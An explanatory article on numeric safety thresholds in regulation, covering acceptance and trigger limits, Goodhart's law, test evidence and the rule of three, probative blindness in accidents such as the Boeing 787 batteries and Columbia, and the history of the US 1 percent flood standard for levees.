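# Numeric safety thresholds in regulation: when compliance is mistaken for safety

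## What numeric safety thresholds are and what they are for

A numeric safety threshold is a fixed number in a rule, technical standard or company policy that determines how something is treated for safety purposes. US law caps the lead in children's products at 100 parts per million. Engineers check American levees against the 1 percent flood, which has a 1 in 100 chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. In the European Union, developers take on extra duties once they have used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose AI model. People had to choose these numbers because "safe" alone is too vague a standard for inspecting a toy or a levee.

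A parent buying the toy, or a family buying a house behind the levee, seldom knows how the number was set, and may take a pass to mean that the toy or the house is safe. That belief is sometimes reasonable and sometimes false assurance, which is confidence in a thing's safety that the evidence does not justify. The two are hard to tell apart, and the people who set the number, test against it and rely on it are usually different people.

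In Flint, Michigan, for example, lead levels in tap water rose after the city switched to corrosive river water, which stripped a protective layer from the pipes (US Environmental Protection Agency [EPA], 2025). By January 2025, the lead reading was 3 parts per billion, against a standard of 15, according to *Flint's drinking water meets higher state safety standard* (King, 2025). The reading is a 90th percentile, so up to a tenth of the samples may have held more. Flint had achieved compliance, meaning that it met the stated requirement, whether or not the water was safe. An opinion article in Bridge Michigan pointed out that the EPA itself defines safe as no lead at all, but conceded that nobody can get every tap to zero with today's pipes and fixtures. Engineers call the risk that remains after a standard is met the residual risk. In Flint this risk is small, but residents can't judge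 its size from the word "compliance".

### Acceptance limits, trigger thresholds and rating scales

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that advised the state's governor, defines a threshold as a "simple decision rule" for giving more scrutiny to anything for which a quantity exceeds a set value. This definition is too narrow for one of the report's own examples, the lead limit for children's products, because a toy that exceeds the limit is banned from sale rather than given more scrutiny.

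The limit on lead in toys is an acceptance limit, a threshold that something must meet before anyone may build, sell or use it. A toy passes if a laboratory finds no more than 100 parts per million of lead in the parts a child can reach. A child who chews a toy that passed may still take in some lead, and the toy may still have a loose part that could choke the child.

Crossing a trigger threshold, by contrast, starts further duties or scrutiny, and being on either side of it certifies nothing. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the EPA's ecological risk assessments, in which assessors first check whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and do a thorough study only if it does. A site below that concentration needs no further study for now. Similarly, banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer attention from the Federal Reserve,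 but no depositor would conclude that a bank with $240 billion must be sound. People make this mistake more easily with contaminants, because the concentration seems so close to the danger itself.

A rating scale lets readers compare things but doesn't set a pass mark. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, scores AI companies' published safety policies in percent, and gives Anthropic's policy 25 percent on whether it defines its risk thresholds quantitatively. If someone who uses a rating, such as an insurer or a tenant, refuses anything below a certain score, that score becomes an acceptance limit, possibly one that the designers of the scale never defended.

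### From a hazard to a certificate

Getting from a hazard to a certificate takes several steps, and information about the hazard is lost at most of them. One step is choosing a quantity to measure. Ideally this would be the risk itself, and a few industries come close. According to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. Most regulators have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk they care about. When a child chews on plastic that contains lead, the risk depends on how much lead reaches the blood, which depends partly on how long the child chews. The laboratory measures the amount of lead in the plastic instead.

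Most risks vary continuously, as the California working group notes, but a threshold's value sets a discrete boundary. A child exposed to 101 parts per million suffers no effect that would not also occur at 99. Choosing the value therefore requires a judgement about how much harm to tolerate and at what cost, and a reader who sees only the number, in a statute or on a label, cannot see that judgement.

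Measurement also involves choices, such as how many samples to take and whether to report the average, the worst case or (as in Flint) the 90th percentile. Certification then turns the measurement into a yes or a no, so a toy with 5 parts per million of lead and a toy with 99 get the same certificate. Shops, importers and parents rely on the certificate without having seen the test, and they may use it to answer questions that the tester never considered. The safety researchers Rae and Alexander call it probative blindness when a procedure makes people more confident than its findings about real problems justify.

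Heim and Koessler break the regulator's share of this work into five linked questions: which risks to counter, which AI models could pose them, which metric picks out those models, at what value, and what to require of models above it. They also advise that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final the requirement based on it should be, which would be useful advice in other fields too. On that view, a rough proxy can be good enough for a trigger threshold, since a false alarm at worst leads to some wasted study. An acceptance limit needs a much better proxy because the decision rests on the number alone.

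### Why regulators use fixed numbers

It helps to see a number next to its rivals. Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, took the US aviation regulator's rule that nobody may fly a commercial airliner after turning 60. He supposed that the rule-maker's real aim was to retire pilots when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeded the cost of finding and training replacements. He then compared three ways of writing that down:

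| Wording of the rule | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| No flying after the 60th birthday | Everyone knows what it means, and anyone can apply it | Grounds many pilots who should keep flying, and may pass some who should stop |
| No flying if the pilot poses an "unreasonable risk" | Short, and apparently faithful to the aim | Different officials will read it in widely different ways |
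| No flying for certain combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on, set out in tables | Objective, and may sort high risks from low ones accurately | Hard to apply |

Diver calls the virtues at stake transparency (the words have a clear, shared meaning), accessibility (people can apply them without much effort) and congruence (the results match the policy's aim). The birthday rule is very transparent and accessible, but its congruence is poor. The rule-maker can't easily fix this by exempting healthy sixty-year-olds, because the exemption needs a definition of "healthy". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, a test of lifting 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes has little to do with flying, and any more careful definition would require the tables again.

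One reason a regulator might accept a fixed age limit is that it is predictable. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content is set afterwards, when someone judges what was done. An airline can plan years ahead around an age limit, but it cannot plan around "unreasonable risk" until it has seen some rulings. Similarly, the California working group observes that an AI developer can estimate training compute while budgeting, whereas test results arrive only after development and effects on the public only after release. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies that set no thresholds in advance will tend to make ad hoc decisions about safety measures, and few people would trust such a decision about an expensive finished product.

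A fixed number also treats people equally, at least in one sense. Diver notes that transparent rules settle in advance who counts as being in the same situation, and keep the outcome from depending on which official decides. Two pilots aged 61 get the same answer whichever inspector they meet. This fairness is more limited than it may appear, because an arbitrary rule can provide it too. Diver gives the example of a rule barring pilots whose surnames end in a vowel, which would also be perfectly transparent.

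Numeric thresholds can also be easy to check. Reading a date of birth takes almost no effort, and an outsider can do it as well as the regulator can. The California working group, citing New York's experience with AI rules, warns that a policy may fail through "widespread null compliance" where companies alone determine whether it covers them. It is harder for companies to quietly exempt themselves when a third party can verify the number.

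The last main argument for numeric thresholds is that they limit officials' discretion and lobbyists' chances to influence it. Diver cites a complaint by Senate committee staff that "vague standards" gave the federal official who charters national banks "unbridled discretion". With a numeric threshold, most of the arguing happens when the regulator sets the number, and everyone affected can watch. Lobbyists may well win at that point, and then the number is bad for everybody at once, but they cannot win again quietly at each licence hearing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies, without a common number, have each written their own thresholds, often tied to internal tests that outsiders cannot audit. A company can therefore justify a given release while claiming commitments much like its competitors', and if one company adopts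 a weaker threshold, the others come under pressure to match it. Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum and a shared way of measuring, with any company free to be stricter.

These arguments are strong, but none of them requires the number to be a good measure of risk. A rule can be predictable, even-handed, cheap to enforce and hard to lobby against even if its threshold is set at the wrong level. The birthday rule would keep nearly all of these advantages if the age were 50 or 70. A regulator may therefore have excellent reasons to adopt a number even if complying with it gives the public little assurance of safety.

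### Goodhart's law

Even a well-chosen number can become less reliable with use. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had been stably related to it. The relationship broke down once the measures became targets, and in 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart drew a general lesson from the episode, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts. The usual wording of that lesson, now called Goodhart's law, comes from Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's study of auditing in British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

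*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes one way this happens. Researchers check a score against existing systems and find that it tracks quality. Developers then build new systems mainly to raise the score. These systems no longer resemble the ones the researchers checked, so the check is no longer good evidence that the score tracks quality, even though nobody has cheated. The same could happen to a strength rating for buildings. If engineers validated it on buildings designed without the rating in mind, it may not be as accurate for buildings designed to reach it.

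The mathematics suggests that the decay is not inevitable, though Strathern's sentence makes it sound so. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine how often the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal is very large. If huge discrepancies are rare enough, a very high score still mostly reflects real quality, but if they are fairly common (a "long-tailed" distribution), the top scores go increasingly to things that merely measure well. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further does not advance the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the simplifying assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. When both had light tails, the dependence did not change the nature of the effect. When the discrepancy was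 heavy-tailed, they could construct a case in which over-optimisation sets in.

These results describe a measure that people push as high as it will go. With a threshold, a manufacturer only has to meet the limit and can then stop, so many products may end up just within it. Whether that is a problem depends on how they got there. A toymaker who takes lead out of the paint to pass the test has removed some of the hazard, which was the purpose of the limit, but one who sends the laboratory the cleanest samples has only changed the test result. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a basis for thresholds on these grounds. Using less compute will generally produce a less capable and less risky model, but a developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without much affecting what it can do.

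### Training compute and capability thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 processor running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so performing 10^25 FLOP in a week would take roughly 53,000 of these processors. Lawmakers use compute as a trigger threshold because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and more capable models have tended to pose more risk. Heim and Koessler favour this use of compute but call it a "very crude proxy".

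A capability threshold describes the level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. One that Anthropic used, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a description is much more directly related to the harm than a count of operations is. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most of these definitions remain qualitative, so somebody must decide what test result would count as "significantly".

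## When passing a threshold is evidence of safety

Passing a test is evidence of safety only to the extent that safe systems pass more often than unsafe ones. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, the chance that a safe system passes divided by the chance that an unsafe one does. Multiplying the odds of safety before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. If the ratio is 1, a pass leaves the odds unchanged, however strict or expensive the test was.

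Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 footbridges and 900 of them are in fact safe, so that the odds of safety before the test are 9 to 1. Safe bridges pass 95 percent of the time. The value of a pass then depends on how the unsafe bridges do:

| | Unsafe bridges pass 20% of the time | Unsafe bridges pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 4.75 | 1.06 |
| Safe bridges that pass | 855 | 855 |
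| Unsafe bridges that pass | 20 | 90 |
| Chance that a bridge that passed is safe | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Chance that a bridge that failed is unsafe | 64% | 18% |

A confidence of 90.5 percent is barely higher than the 90 percent the inspector could have assumed without testing. The weakness would be hard to notice because nine in ten certified bridges would still give no trouble, and the inspector could cite that record in good faith. Judging the test requires knowing how often unsafe bridges pass, and a record of passes and failures doesn't include that rate.

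### Designing to the test

A manufacturer who knows the test can fix whatever it measures and leave the rest alone. Unsafe products then pass more often, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

Car makers seem to have done something like this. *Small overlap gap* (2016), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that rates cars by crashing them, discusses a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier. Engineers crashed seven small SUVs with good ratings on that test at 40 mph, this time with the front corner on the passenger's side hitting the barrier. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. IIHS (2017), which also counted near-identical models sold under other names, reported two good results, four acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

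A good rating was still evidence that the car protected its driver, but it was much weaker evidence about the passenger, and a buyer might well have assumed that both sides were alike. The sample is small and includes no cars with poor driver-side ratings, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from it. IIHS responded by adding a passenger-side test. Its roof-strength test already avoided the problem more neatly. Mays explains in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* that IIHS picks the side to test at random, so makers have to reinforce both.

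Researchers can estimate the drift more precisely for fuel economy, though it is not a safety measure, because they can compare laboratory results with driving on real roads. In Europe the gap between the two grew to an average of more than 50 percent for 2014 models, according to *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*. About 65 percent of the improvement measured in laboratories since the policy began was false.

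A test can also lose its power to distinguish because the things it tests have become safer. An earlier IIHS crash test, in which more of the car's front hit the barrier, led carmakers to improve their cars, and IIHS reports that most models came to earn good ratings. Once nearly every car passes, a pass does little to distinguish one car from another, but the average car may be much safer than before. In the footbridge example, this would be like raising the number of safe bridges from 900 to 990.

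Even a certificate that only requires companies to have certain processes and procedures can indicate safety. OHSAS 18001 was a voluntary workplace safety standard of this kind. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) matched certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US injury data. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and the researchers estimate that certification cut cases by a further 20 percent. Both effects make the certificate a fair sign of a safer workplace, at least on average. In other settings, though, the workplaces seeking certification could be the less safe ones, if companies with bad records wanted to repair their reputations.

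People often allege false assurance without this kind of evidence. In *False Sense of Security* (2018), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman observes that critics make the charge only against precautions they already dislike. California, for example, repealed a rule requiring food workers to wear gloves, on the grounds that gloves made them careless. By Sandman's definition, a precaution gives a false sense of security if it increases people's sense of safety more than their actual safety. Proving the charge requires measuring both. People can also underrate a precaution that works.

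### When a test finds no failures

Safety tests often end with no failures, but this doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned surgeons about this because some were reporting series of operations without a death. They recommended a formula now known as the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

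The rule comes from the probability of seeing no failures in n trials, which is (1 − p)^n if a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n. The same calculation works for operations, brake applications or an AI model's answers in an evaluation, as long as the trials are independent and resemble real use, unlike 30,000 stops by one car on a dry track.

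If the target is at most one failure in 10,000 uses, a hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 percent, which is 300 times the target. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses, ten times too often, would pass all hundred trials about 90 percent of the time, so the test is about as useless as the weaker of the two footbridge tests.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets the target takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. This is hard on manufacturers, because a system that just meets the target, failing on average once in 10,000 uses, has only a 5 percent chance of passing. Even a system ten times better than the target would fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

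Some statisticians think the rule of three is too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use everything they know about an event, including what they knew before the trials, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. The rule can also make a better record look worse, because a surgeon with no deaths in 50 operations gets an upper bound of 6 percent, while one with a single death in 50 may report the observed rate of 2 percent.

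These are fair objections to using the bound as a best estimate. They are weaker when a regulator must decide whether to believe a manufacturer, because the manufacturer's prior confidence is part of what the test is supposed to check.

### Probative blindness

Testing can't practically show that a very rare failure is rare enough. The safety assessment for the Boeing 787 airliner put the chance that a battery cell would vent smoke below one in ten billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 30 billion flight hours without a cell venting smoke. Engineers have to rely on analysis instead, and *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) examines how such analyses can fail.

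They distinguish three roles of safety work. Ensurance makes a system safer, for example by adding a second, different way to perform a safety function. Assessment improves knowledge about how safe the system is. Assurance demonstrates safety, often to people who weren't involved in the other work. One activity can fill several roles, and regulators typically assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would have revealed danger just as readily. If it would not have, the activity is probatively blind and makes people more confident than its findings justify.

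Rae and Alexander's full definition of probative blindness has three elements:

- There is a specific activity at a particular time. The fault lies in one use of a technique, and the technique may work well elsewhere.
- People intend the activity to provide new information about safety, or believe that it does. A poster campaign doesn't count.
- The organisation's beliefs about safety do not change as a result.

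They applied the definition to four cases: two battery failures on Boeing 787s in 2013, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion in 2010, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and an Australian home insulation programme in which four people died in 2009 and 2010. From the official reports they listed every safety activity. They then set aside those that never took place, that changed beliefs without leading to action, that nobody meant to be informative, or that had no bearing on the accident. These remained:

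| Case | Activity | What it failed to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 | The battery maker drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit | Overheating could spread from cell to cell |
| | The maker scanned finished batteries for defects | Debris and wrinkles, which were too small for the scanner's settings |
| | Safety assessment of the electrical system | The true failure rate: two batteries failed within 52,000 flight hours |
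| | Reviews by Boeing and the US aviation regulator | The faulty assumption that a short circuit would stay in one cell |
| Deepwater Horizon | Laboratory tests of the cement | The cement was unstable. Three tests indicated this, but staff blamed the tests |
| | Pressure tests of the sealed well | The cement barrier was leaking |
| | Risk analysis of the blowout preventer, the device meant to cut and seal the pipe | A buckled pipe is hard to cut |
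| Columbia | Reviews of foam damage on three earlier flights | Foam could endanger a later flight |
| | Briefing before the previous mission, citing a 99% chance of no foam loss from one area | Investigators later put the chance of losing the foam ramp there at about 10% |
| | Damage analysis during the last flight | The wing damage made re-entry unsafe |
| Home insulation | Meeting with the industry | The danger of electrocution, although the industry raised deaths in New Zealand |
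| | Risk register | Training and workplace safety, which dropped off the list |
| | Audits | Unsafe work, because auditors were mostly looking for fraud |
| | Briefings to the minister after the first death | The urgency of withdrawing foil insulation |

Some of these activities, such as the battery scanner, could not have found the problem. Others did find it, but people explained the finding away. When pressure rose during the Deepwater Horizon tests, the crew put it down to a "bladder effect" in the pipe, tried a different procedure and accepted that result. Rae and Alexander call repeating a test until it passes "double dipping". An unsafe system with a 20 percent chance of passing each independent attempt has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

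Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that encourage blindness: strong prior belief in safety, a shift in aim from safety to compliance, treating a lack of findings as success, a wish for certainty, too little skill or information, distance between analysts and designers, and difficulty acting on bad news. Prior belief was strong in most of these cases. The battery maker had more than 14,000 similar cells in service without a runaway fire, and shuttles had flown 111 successful missions. The team that wrote a safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, also began by believing it was safe. The official US report on the first 787 fire uses the word "compliance" 58 times and "risk" only 18 times. Almost every mention of compliance concerns an activity that met its requirements before the fire but looked inadequate afterwards.

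Hindsight limits what a study like this can establish. A witness who says "I should have known" is describing what they think after the accident. Rae and Alexander therefore prefer to infer beliefs from what people did at the time, but this works only if those people acted reasonably on what they believed. Otherwise a reckless manager who knew of the danger looks the same as a careful one who did not. Hindsight is also why the definition depends on whether beliefs changed, regardless of whether they were true. But a sound test of a safe system also leaves beliefs unchanged, so it is better to ask whether the activity would have changed them if the system had been dangerous.

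All four cases ended badly, so every activity in the table let a danger through, and the study cannot show how many dangers similar reviews caught elsewhere. Rae and Alexander offer their seven conditions only as "cautious hypotheses" and want researchers to examine safety work where no accident has followed.

### Three routes from compliance to confidence

The simplest way to become too confident is to misread a test result. The battery maker may have done this with its nail test. It concluded from one documented trial that a short circuit would not spread, but one trial without spreading rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only a probability of spreading above 95 percent. Engineers can learn more from a test than the number of passes and failures, but this one used a development battery and was run below the battery's maximum operating temperature.

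Other people rely on an analysis they never saw. Thales, which designed the subsystem containing the 787's batteries, used the battery maker's figures. Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the regulator reviewed Boeing's. Four organisations had now accepted the battery, largely because of the same test. If each approval had been independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.75, odds of 9 to 1 would have risen to about 4,600 to 1. Because the approvals all relied on one test, the right figure is about 43 to 1. Doubts can also get lost as a finding is passed on. The engineers who assessed Columbia's wing were not very confident in their own finding, but the mission's managers took it as confirmation that the damage was insignificant. Relying on other people's analysis is often reasonable for each person, since nobody can recheck everything.

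A third reason people accept compliance in place of safety is that they want to discharge their responsibility, which they can do without believing that the thing is safe. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007), a study of nursing home inspection in the United States, England and Australia, describes regulatory ritualism, in which people accept the official means of reaching a goal but lose all focus on the goal. When inspectors required one American home to put goals in residents' care plans, the staff wrote goals such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week". The inspectors thought the home should probably close, but a facility's lawyer had recently given them a hard time in another case, and they did little. Care assistants produce paperwork for nurses, nurses for administrators, administrators for inspectors, and so on up to politicians, in what the book calls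 a "chain of comfort". This gives false assurance mainly to residents' families and the public.

More precise rules may not help with ritualism. *The Politics of Legalism*, by Braithwaite and Braithwaite, reports evidence from nursing homes that regulators do not always enforce precise rules more reliably than vague standards. American inspectors had around a thousand rules to check and forgot many of them. Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards, discussed the evidence on each, and agreed closely with one another (0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement). This counts against having a great many precise rules, though, and a single number is much easier to remember. Ritualism is not inevitable either. For *Performing Regulation*, Heimer and Gazley watched inspections at five HIV clinics and found that prepared performances sometimes gave way to real cooperation over how to apply the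 rules.

Observation can help to tell the three routes apart:

- **Mistaken inference.** Give the people who saw the result the rule-of-three bound, or the rate at which unsafe systems pass. If their confidence drops, they had misread the evidence.
- **Reliance at a distance.** Ask people at each stage how confident they are and what they have read. If confidence rises with distance from the test, and falls when people see the original analysis, the trouble lies in what was lost on the way.
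- **Discharging responsibility.** Look for private doubts behind a public pass, for cheap checks that nobody will make, and for conduct that changes when inspectors are due. Braithwaite and colleagues once arrived half an hour early for an inspection in Sydney and found staff spraying fragrance to hide the smell of urine.

A single incident may fit more than one route. When an inquiry asked the Australian minister responsible for the insulation programme why he had not found out how much risk remained, he replied that his department would have highlighted it if necessary. That could be ordinary trust in advisers or a way of avoiding the problem. To tell which, we would need to know what he did when bad news reached him.

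The remedies differ too. People who misread results need clearer statements of what a test covers and how high the failure rate could still be after a pass. People at a distance need the assumptions and doubts along with the conclusion, or an independent test. Reducing ritualism requires unannounced visits, attention to outcomes, and enough time and money that finding a problem is not a disaster for whoever finds it. A remedy for one problem can make another worse. For example, sending everyone the full analysis helps those who would read it, but can add to the ritualism in an organisation that mainly wants a complete file, because staff have another document to sign.

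## How the 1 percent flood became a standard for levees

A levee is a bank of earth, or sometimes a wall, that keeps a river or the sea off low ground. Until the 1950s, the only flood standards in the United States were those engineers used to design such works. These standards were demanding. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, designed for the "maximum probable flood". The Army Corps of Engineers designed for the "standard project flood", the flood expected from the most severe weather and river conditions reasonably characteristic of a region. Neither flood had a stated probability, and the geographer Rutherford Platt jokes in the ASFPM Foundation's *Reducing Flood Losses* (2004) that vagueness made the Corps's standard "impossible to question".

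Both agencies later began advising towns on where to build, and they wanted to base that advice on a less extreme flood. In 1953 the TVA chose one that comes about every 50 years. After 1960 the Corps chose one close to the 1 percent flood, then known as the 100-year flood, and the two agencies soon agreed on that. The Soil Conservation Service used the 25-year flood for farmland and the 100-year flood for towns. The US Geological Survey stopped at the 50-year flood, because estimating rarer floods meant extrapolating beyond anything on record.

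### The Chicago seminar

In 1968 Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program, which offers federal flood insurance in towns that control building on flood-prone land. The law did not specify how rare a flood the towns should plan for. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) hired the University of Chicago to hold a seminar on the question. The geographer Gilbert White chaired the seminar, which met from 16 to 18 December 1968.

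According to Nick Lally, whose recollections Michael Robinson of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) quotes in his history of the standard, the working group responsible for choosing the flood deliberated for about a day and a half and had no time for economic analysis. It settled on the 100-year flood as a compromise that everyone present could support. One member wanted to allow local exceptions, but the others thought that a new and badly needed programme should not start with complications.

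Accounts differ on how much evidence the experts had. John Sheaffer, another contributor to the forum, writes that nobody had data on 100-year floods, since few river gauges had a century of records, but that the number had "a nice sound" and would give an illusion of safety. Francis Reilly, who worked on the insurance programme from 1973 to 1993, finds the choice unsurprising, because a 1966 HUD study had already estimated losses for land that floods at different frequencies. Both accounts can be true, because the 1966 figures showed that expected losses differ enormously between frequently and rarely flooded land, but not where to draw a line. The seminar listed as an open question whether damage has a natural break at any particular frequency.

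The 1 percent flood became a binding standard in stages. HUD's first rule, in 1969, used it for maps and asked towns only to consider it. The rule of September 1971 tied the programme's building requirements to it. In 1973 it was the main issue at Senate hearings on a bill to make flood insurance compulsory for many buyers. Savannah testified that floods had cost the city $10 million since 1900, and that meeting the standard would cost between $100 million and $700 million. Senators heard proposals for a 50-year flood, for the worst flood on record and for a flexible standard. Jon Kusler, who supported the 100-year flood, worried that it might be too lax. The committee called it reasonable, which largely settled the matter.

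Ten years later the White House budget office, looking for regulations to cut, told FEMA to review the standard. FEMA received 105 comments, overwhelmingly in favour of keeping it, and again nobody compared costs with benefits. FEMA reported that it had found no better alternative and no evidence to justify the expense of switching. The budget office agreed, citing the standard's "widespread use". Widespread use is a real reason to keep a number, because changing it means redrawing thousands of maps, but it would apply to almost any number after a decade of use.

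### White's regret and the case for one number

White had testified for the standard in 1973, but he came to regret part of it. In a 1985 interview published in *Water Resources People and Issues* (Reuss, 1993), he recalled that the programme "initially had to have some figure to use" and joked that his TVA colleagues were "parties to the crime". He blamed the government's hurry to cover the whole country, which led it to impose a single criterion where different places needed different ones. His main worry was that, with a single line, towns would regulate building up to it and ignore rarer floods. He wanted every community to ask what it would do in a 500-year or 1,000-year flood.

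The defenders' answer is mostly practical. Reilly points out that the same line serves for maps, building rules and insurance rates, and that a standard has to be something officials can apply consistently, defend in court and get through Congress. He estimates that a 50-year standard would have raised the average premium in ordinary flood zones from about $325 to more than $600. FEMA's figures also suggest that the rules work, since buildings that comply with them suffer about 80 percent less flood damage a year than buildings that don't, though some of that gap may come from where the buildings stand. Savannah's testimony suggests that many towns would have used the freedom White wanted to ask for a standard based on a smaller flood.

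A 2006 review for FEMA, led by the engineer Gerald Galloway, accepted much of both arguments. The National Research Council's *Levees and the National Flood Insurance Program* (2013) reports that the review recommended keeping 1 percent as the single national standard for federal restrictions on land use. States and towns could set stricter standards where health and safety called for them. For levees protecting cities, the review proposed the 500-year flood as the standard.

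### What 1 percent a year adds up to

A house may stand for a century, so the chance of a flood in its lifetime is much higher than the yearly 1 percent, which sounds small to most people. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a flood with probability p in any year has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of coming at least once in n years, as long as one year's weather doesn't affect the next.

| Chance in any year | Common name | At least one in 30 years | At least one in 100 years |
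|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-year flood | 79% | 99% |
| 2% | 50-year flood | 45% | 87% |
| 1% | 100-year flood | 26% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 500-year flood | 6% | 18% |

Someone who takes out a 30-year mortgage on a house at the edge of the 1 percent floodplain has about a one in four chance of seeing a 1 percent flood before paying off the loan. The chance reaches 50 percent after 69 years. Among 100 towns on unconnected rivers, the chance that at least one has its 100-year flood in any given year is 63 percent, which is partly why such floods seem to be in the news so often.

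The old name, "100-year flood," encourages people to expect a century between floods. In 1976 a federal committee of hydrologists asked agencies to use terms that conveyed probability, but HUD put "base flood" into its regulations instead. That term avoids the misunderstanding, but a homeowner learns nothing from it. Robinson notes that the old name remained on the maps.

The 26 percent applies only at the outer edge of the floodplain. Closer to the river, smaller and more frequent floods reach the house too, so the chance is higher. Behind a levee, the chance also depends on the levee, which may hold in the 1 percent flood or break in a smaller one. The formula also assumes that p is known and stays the same for 30 years, but hydrologists estimate it from short records, and it changes.

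### From land to levees

The Chicago group had chosen the 1 percent flood as a trigger threshold for land. If that flood would reach a plot, the owner had to build at a higher elevation and, after 1973, often had to buy insurance. The threshold could serve this purpose even if land just outside the line was not safe.

The 1 percent flood became a standard for levees almost by accident. When contractors began drawing the flood maps, they found towns whose levees had already held back what people took to be a 1 percent flood, and both the towns and the contractors asked whether the land behind those levees could be left off the maps. After the 1973 hearings, the federal insurance administrators agreed, provided that the levee protected against the 1 percent, or 100-year, flood. A National Research Council committee found no sign in 2013 that anyone had written this down as a regulation. In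 many cases, mapmakers accepted a levee without an inspection because the federal government had built it or because it had survived a significant flood.

For levees, the 1 percent flood had become an acceptance limit, and mistakes could do more harm than on open land. When the line on open land is drawn too low, some houses just outside it will occasionally flood, but a levee that is too low can let water fill a whole town that has built as though it were dry. The Corps told its staff in the 1970s that high levees in cities should be designed for at least the standard project flood where exceeding the design flow would cause a catastrophe. In 1977 it told HUD that building urban levees to the 1 percent flood could be imprudent, and HUD's own engineers also favoured the larger flood.

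In 1980 the federal insurance administrator, G. M. Jimenez, made the same case in a memorandum to the director of FEMA, which by then ran the programme. Jimenez estimated that levee failure or overtopping played a part in about a third of all flood disasters, and also raised a concern that towns were building levees to the 100-year level solely to get land out of the flood zone. This is close to Goodhart's law, because a town that only wants the map changed has no reason to build higher than the 1 percent flood, as it might well do if it wanted safety.

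FEMA wrote engineering criteria for levees in 1985 but kept the 1 percent flood as the standard. After the Mississippi floods of 1993, a White House committee recommended using the standard project flood for population centres behind levees, but neither Congress nor the administration acted on the recommendation. The obvious reason is cost, since raising a levee can cost a town tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A levee built for the 1 percent flood also still stops many smaller floods.

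### Certification and accreditation

Levee certification is the engineering finding that a levee meets the criteria for the 1 percent flood. Accreditation is FEMA's recognition of that finding on its maps. The criteria are in Title 44 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 65.10, and the process runs as follows:

1. The levee's owner, often a local body, assembles the evidence. The top of a river levee must normally stand at least 3 feet above the expected level of the 1 percent flood. Engineers call this margin freeboard, and it allows for waves, debris and errors in the estimate. The rule adds a foot near structures and half a foot at the upstream end. By the text that the National Research Council reprints, an owner may ask for an exception, with an analysis of how uncertain the flood level is.
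2. Engineers also check the gates, erosion protection, foundations, settlement and the drainage of rain that collects behind the levee. The owner must have plans for operation and maintenance under the control of a government body.
3. A registered professional engineer certifies the data. Alternatively, a federal agency that designs levees may certify that this one has been adequately designed and built.
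4. FEMA reviews the file. The American Surveyor's *Life Behind Levees* (2011) describes FEMA's guidance of 2010, which makes the review a "completeness check" in three tiers and disclaims any finding on how the levee will perform in a flood.
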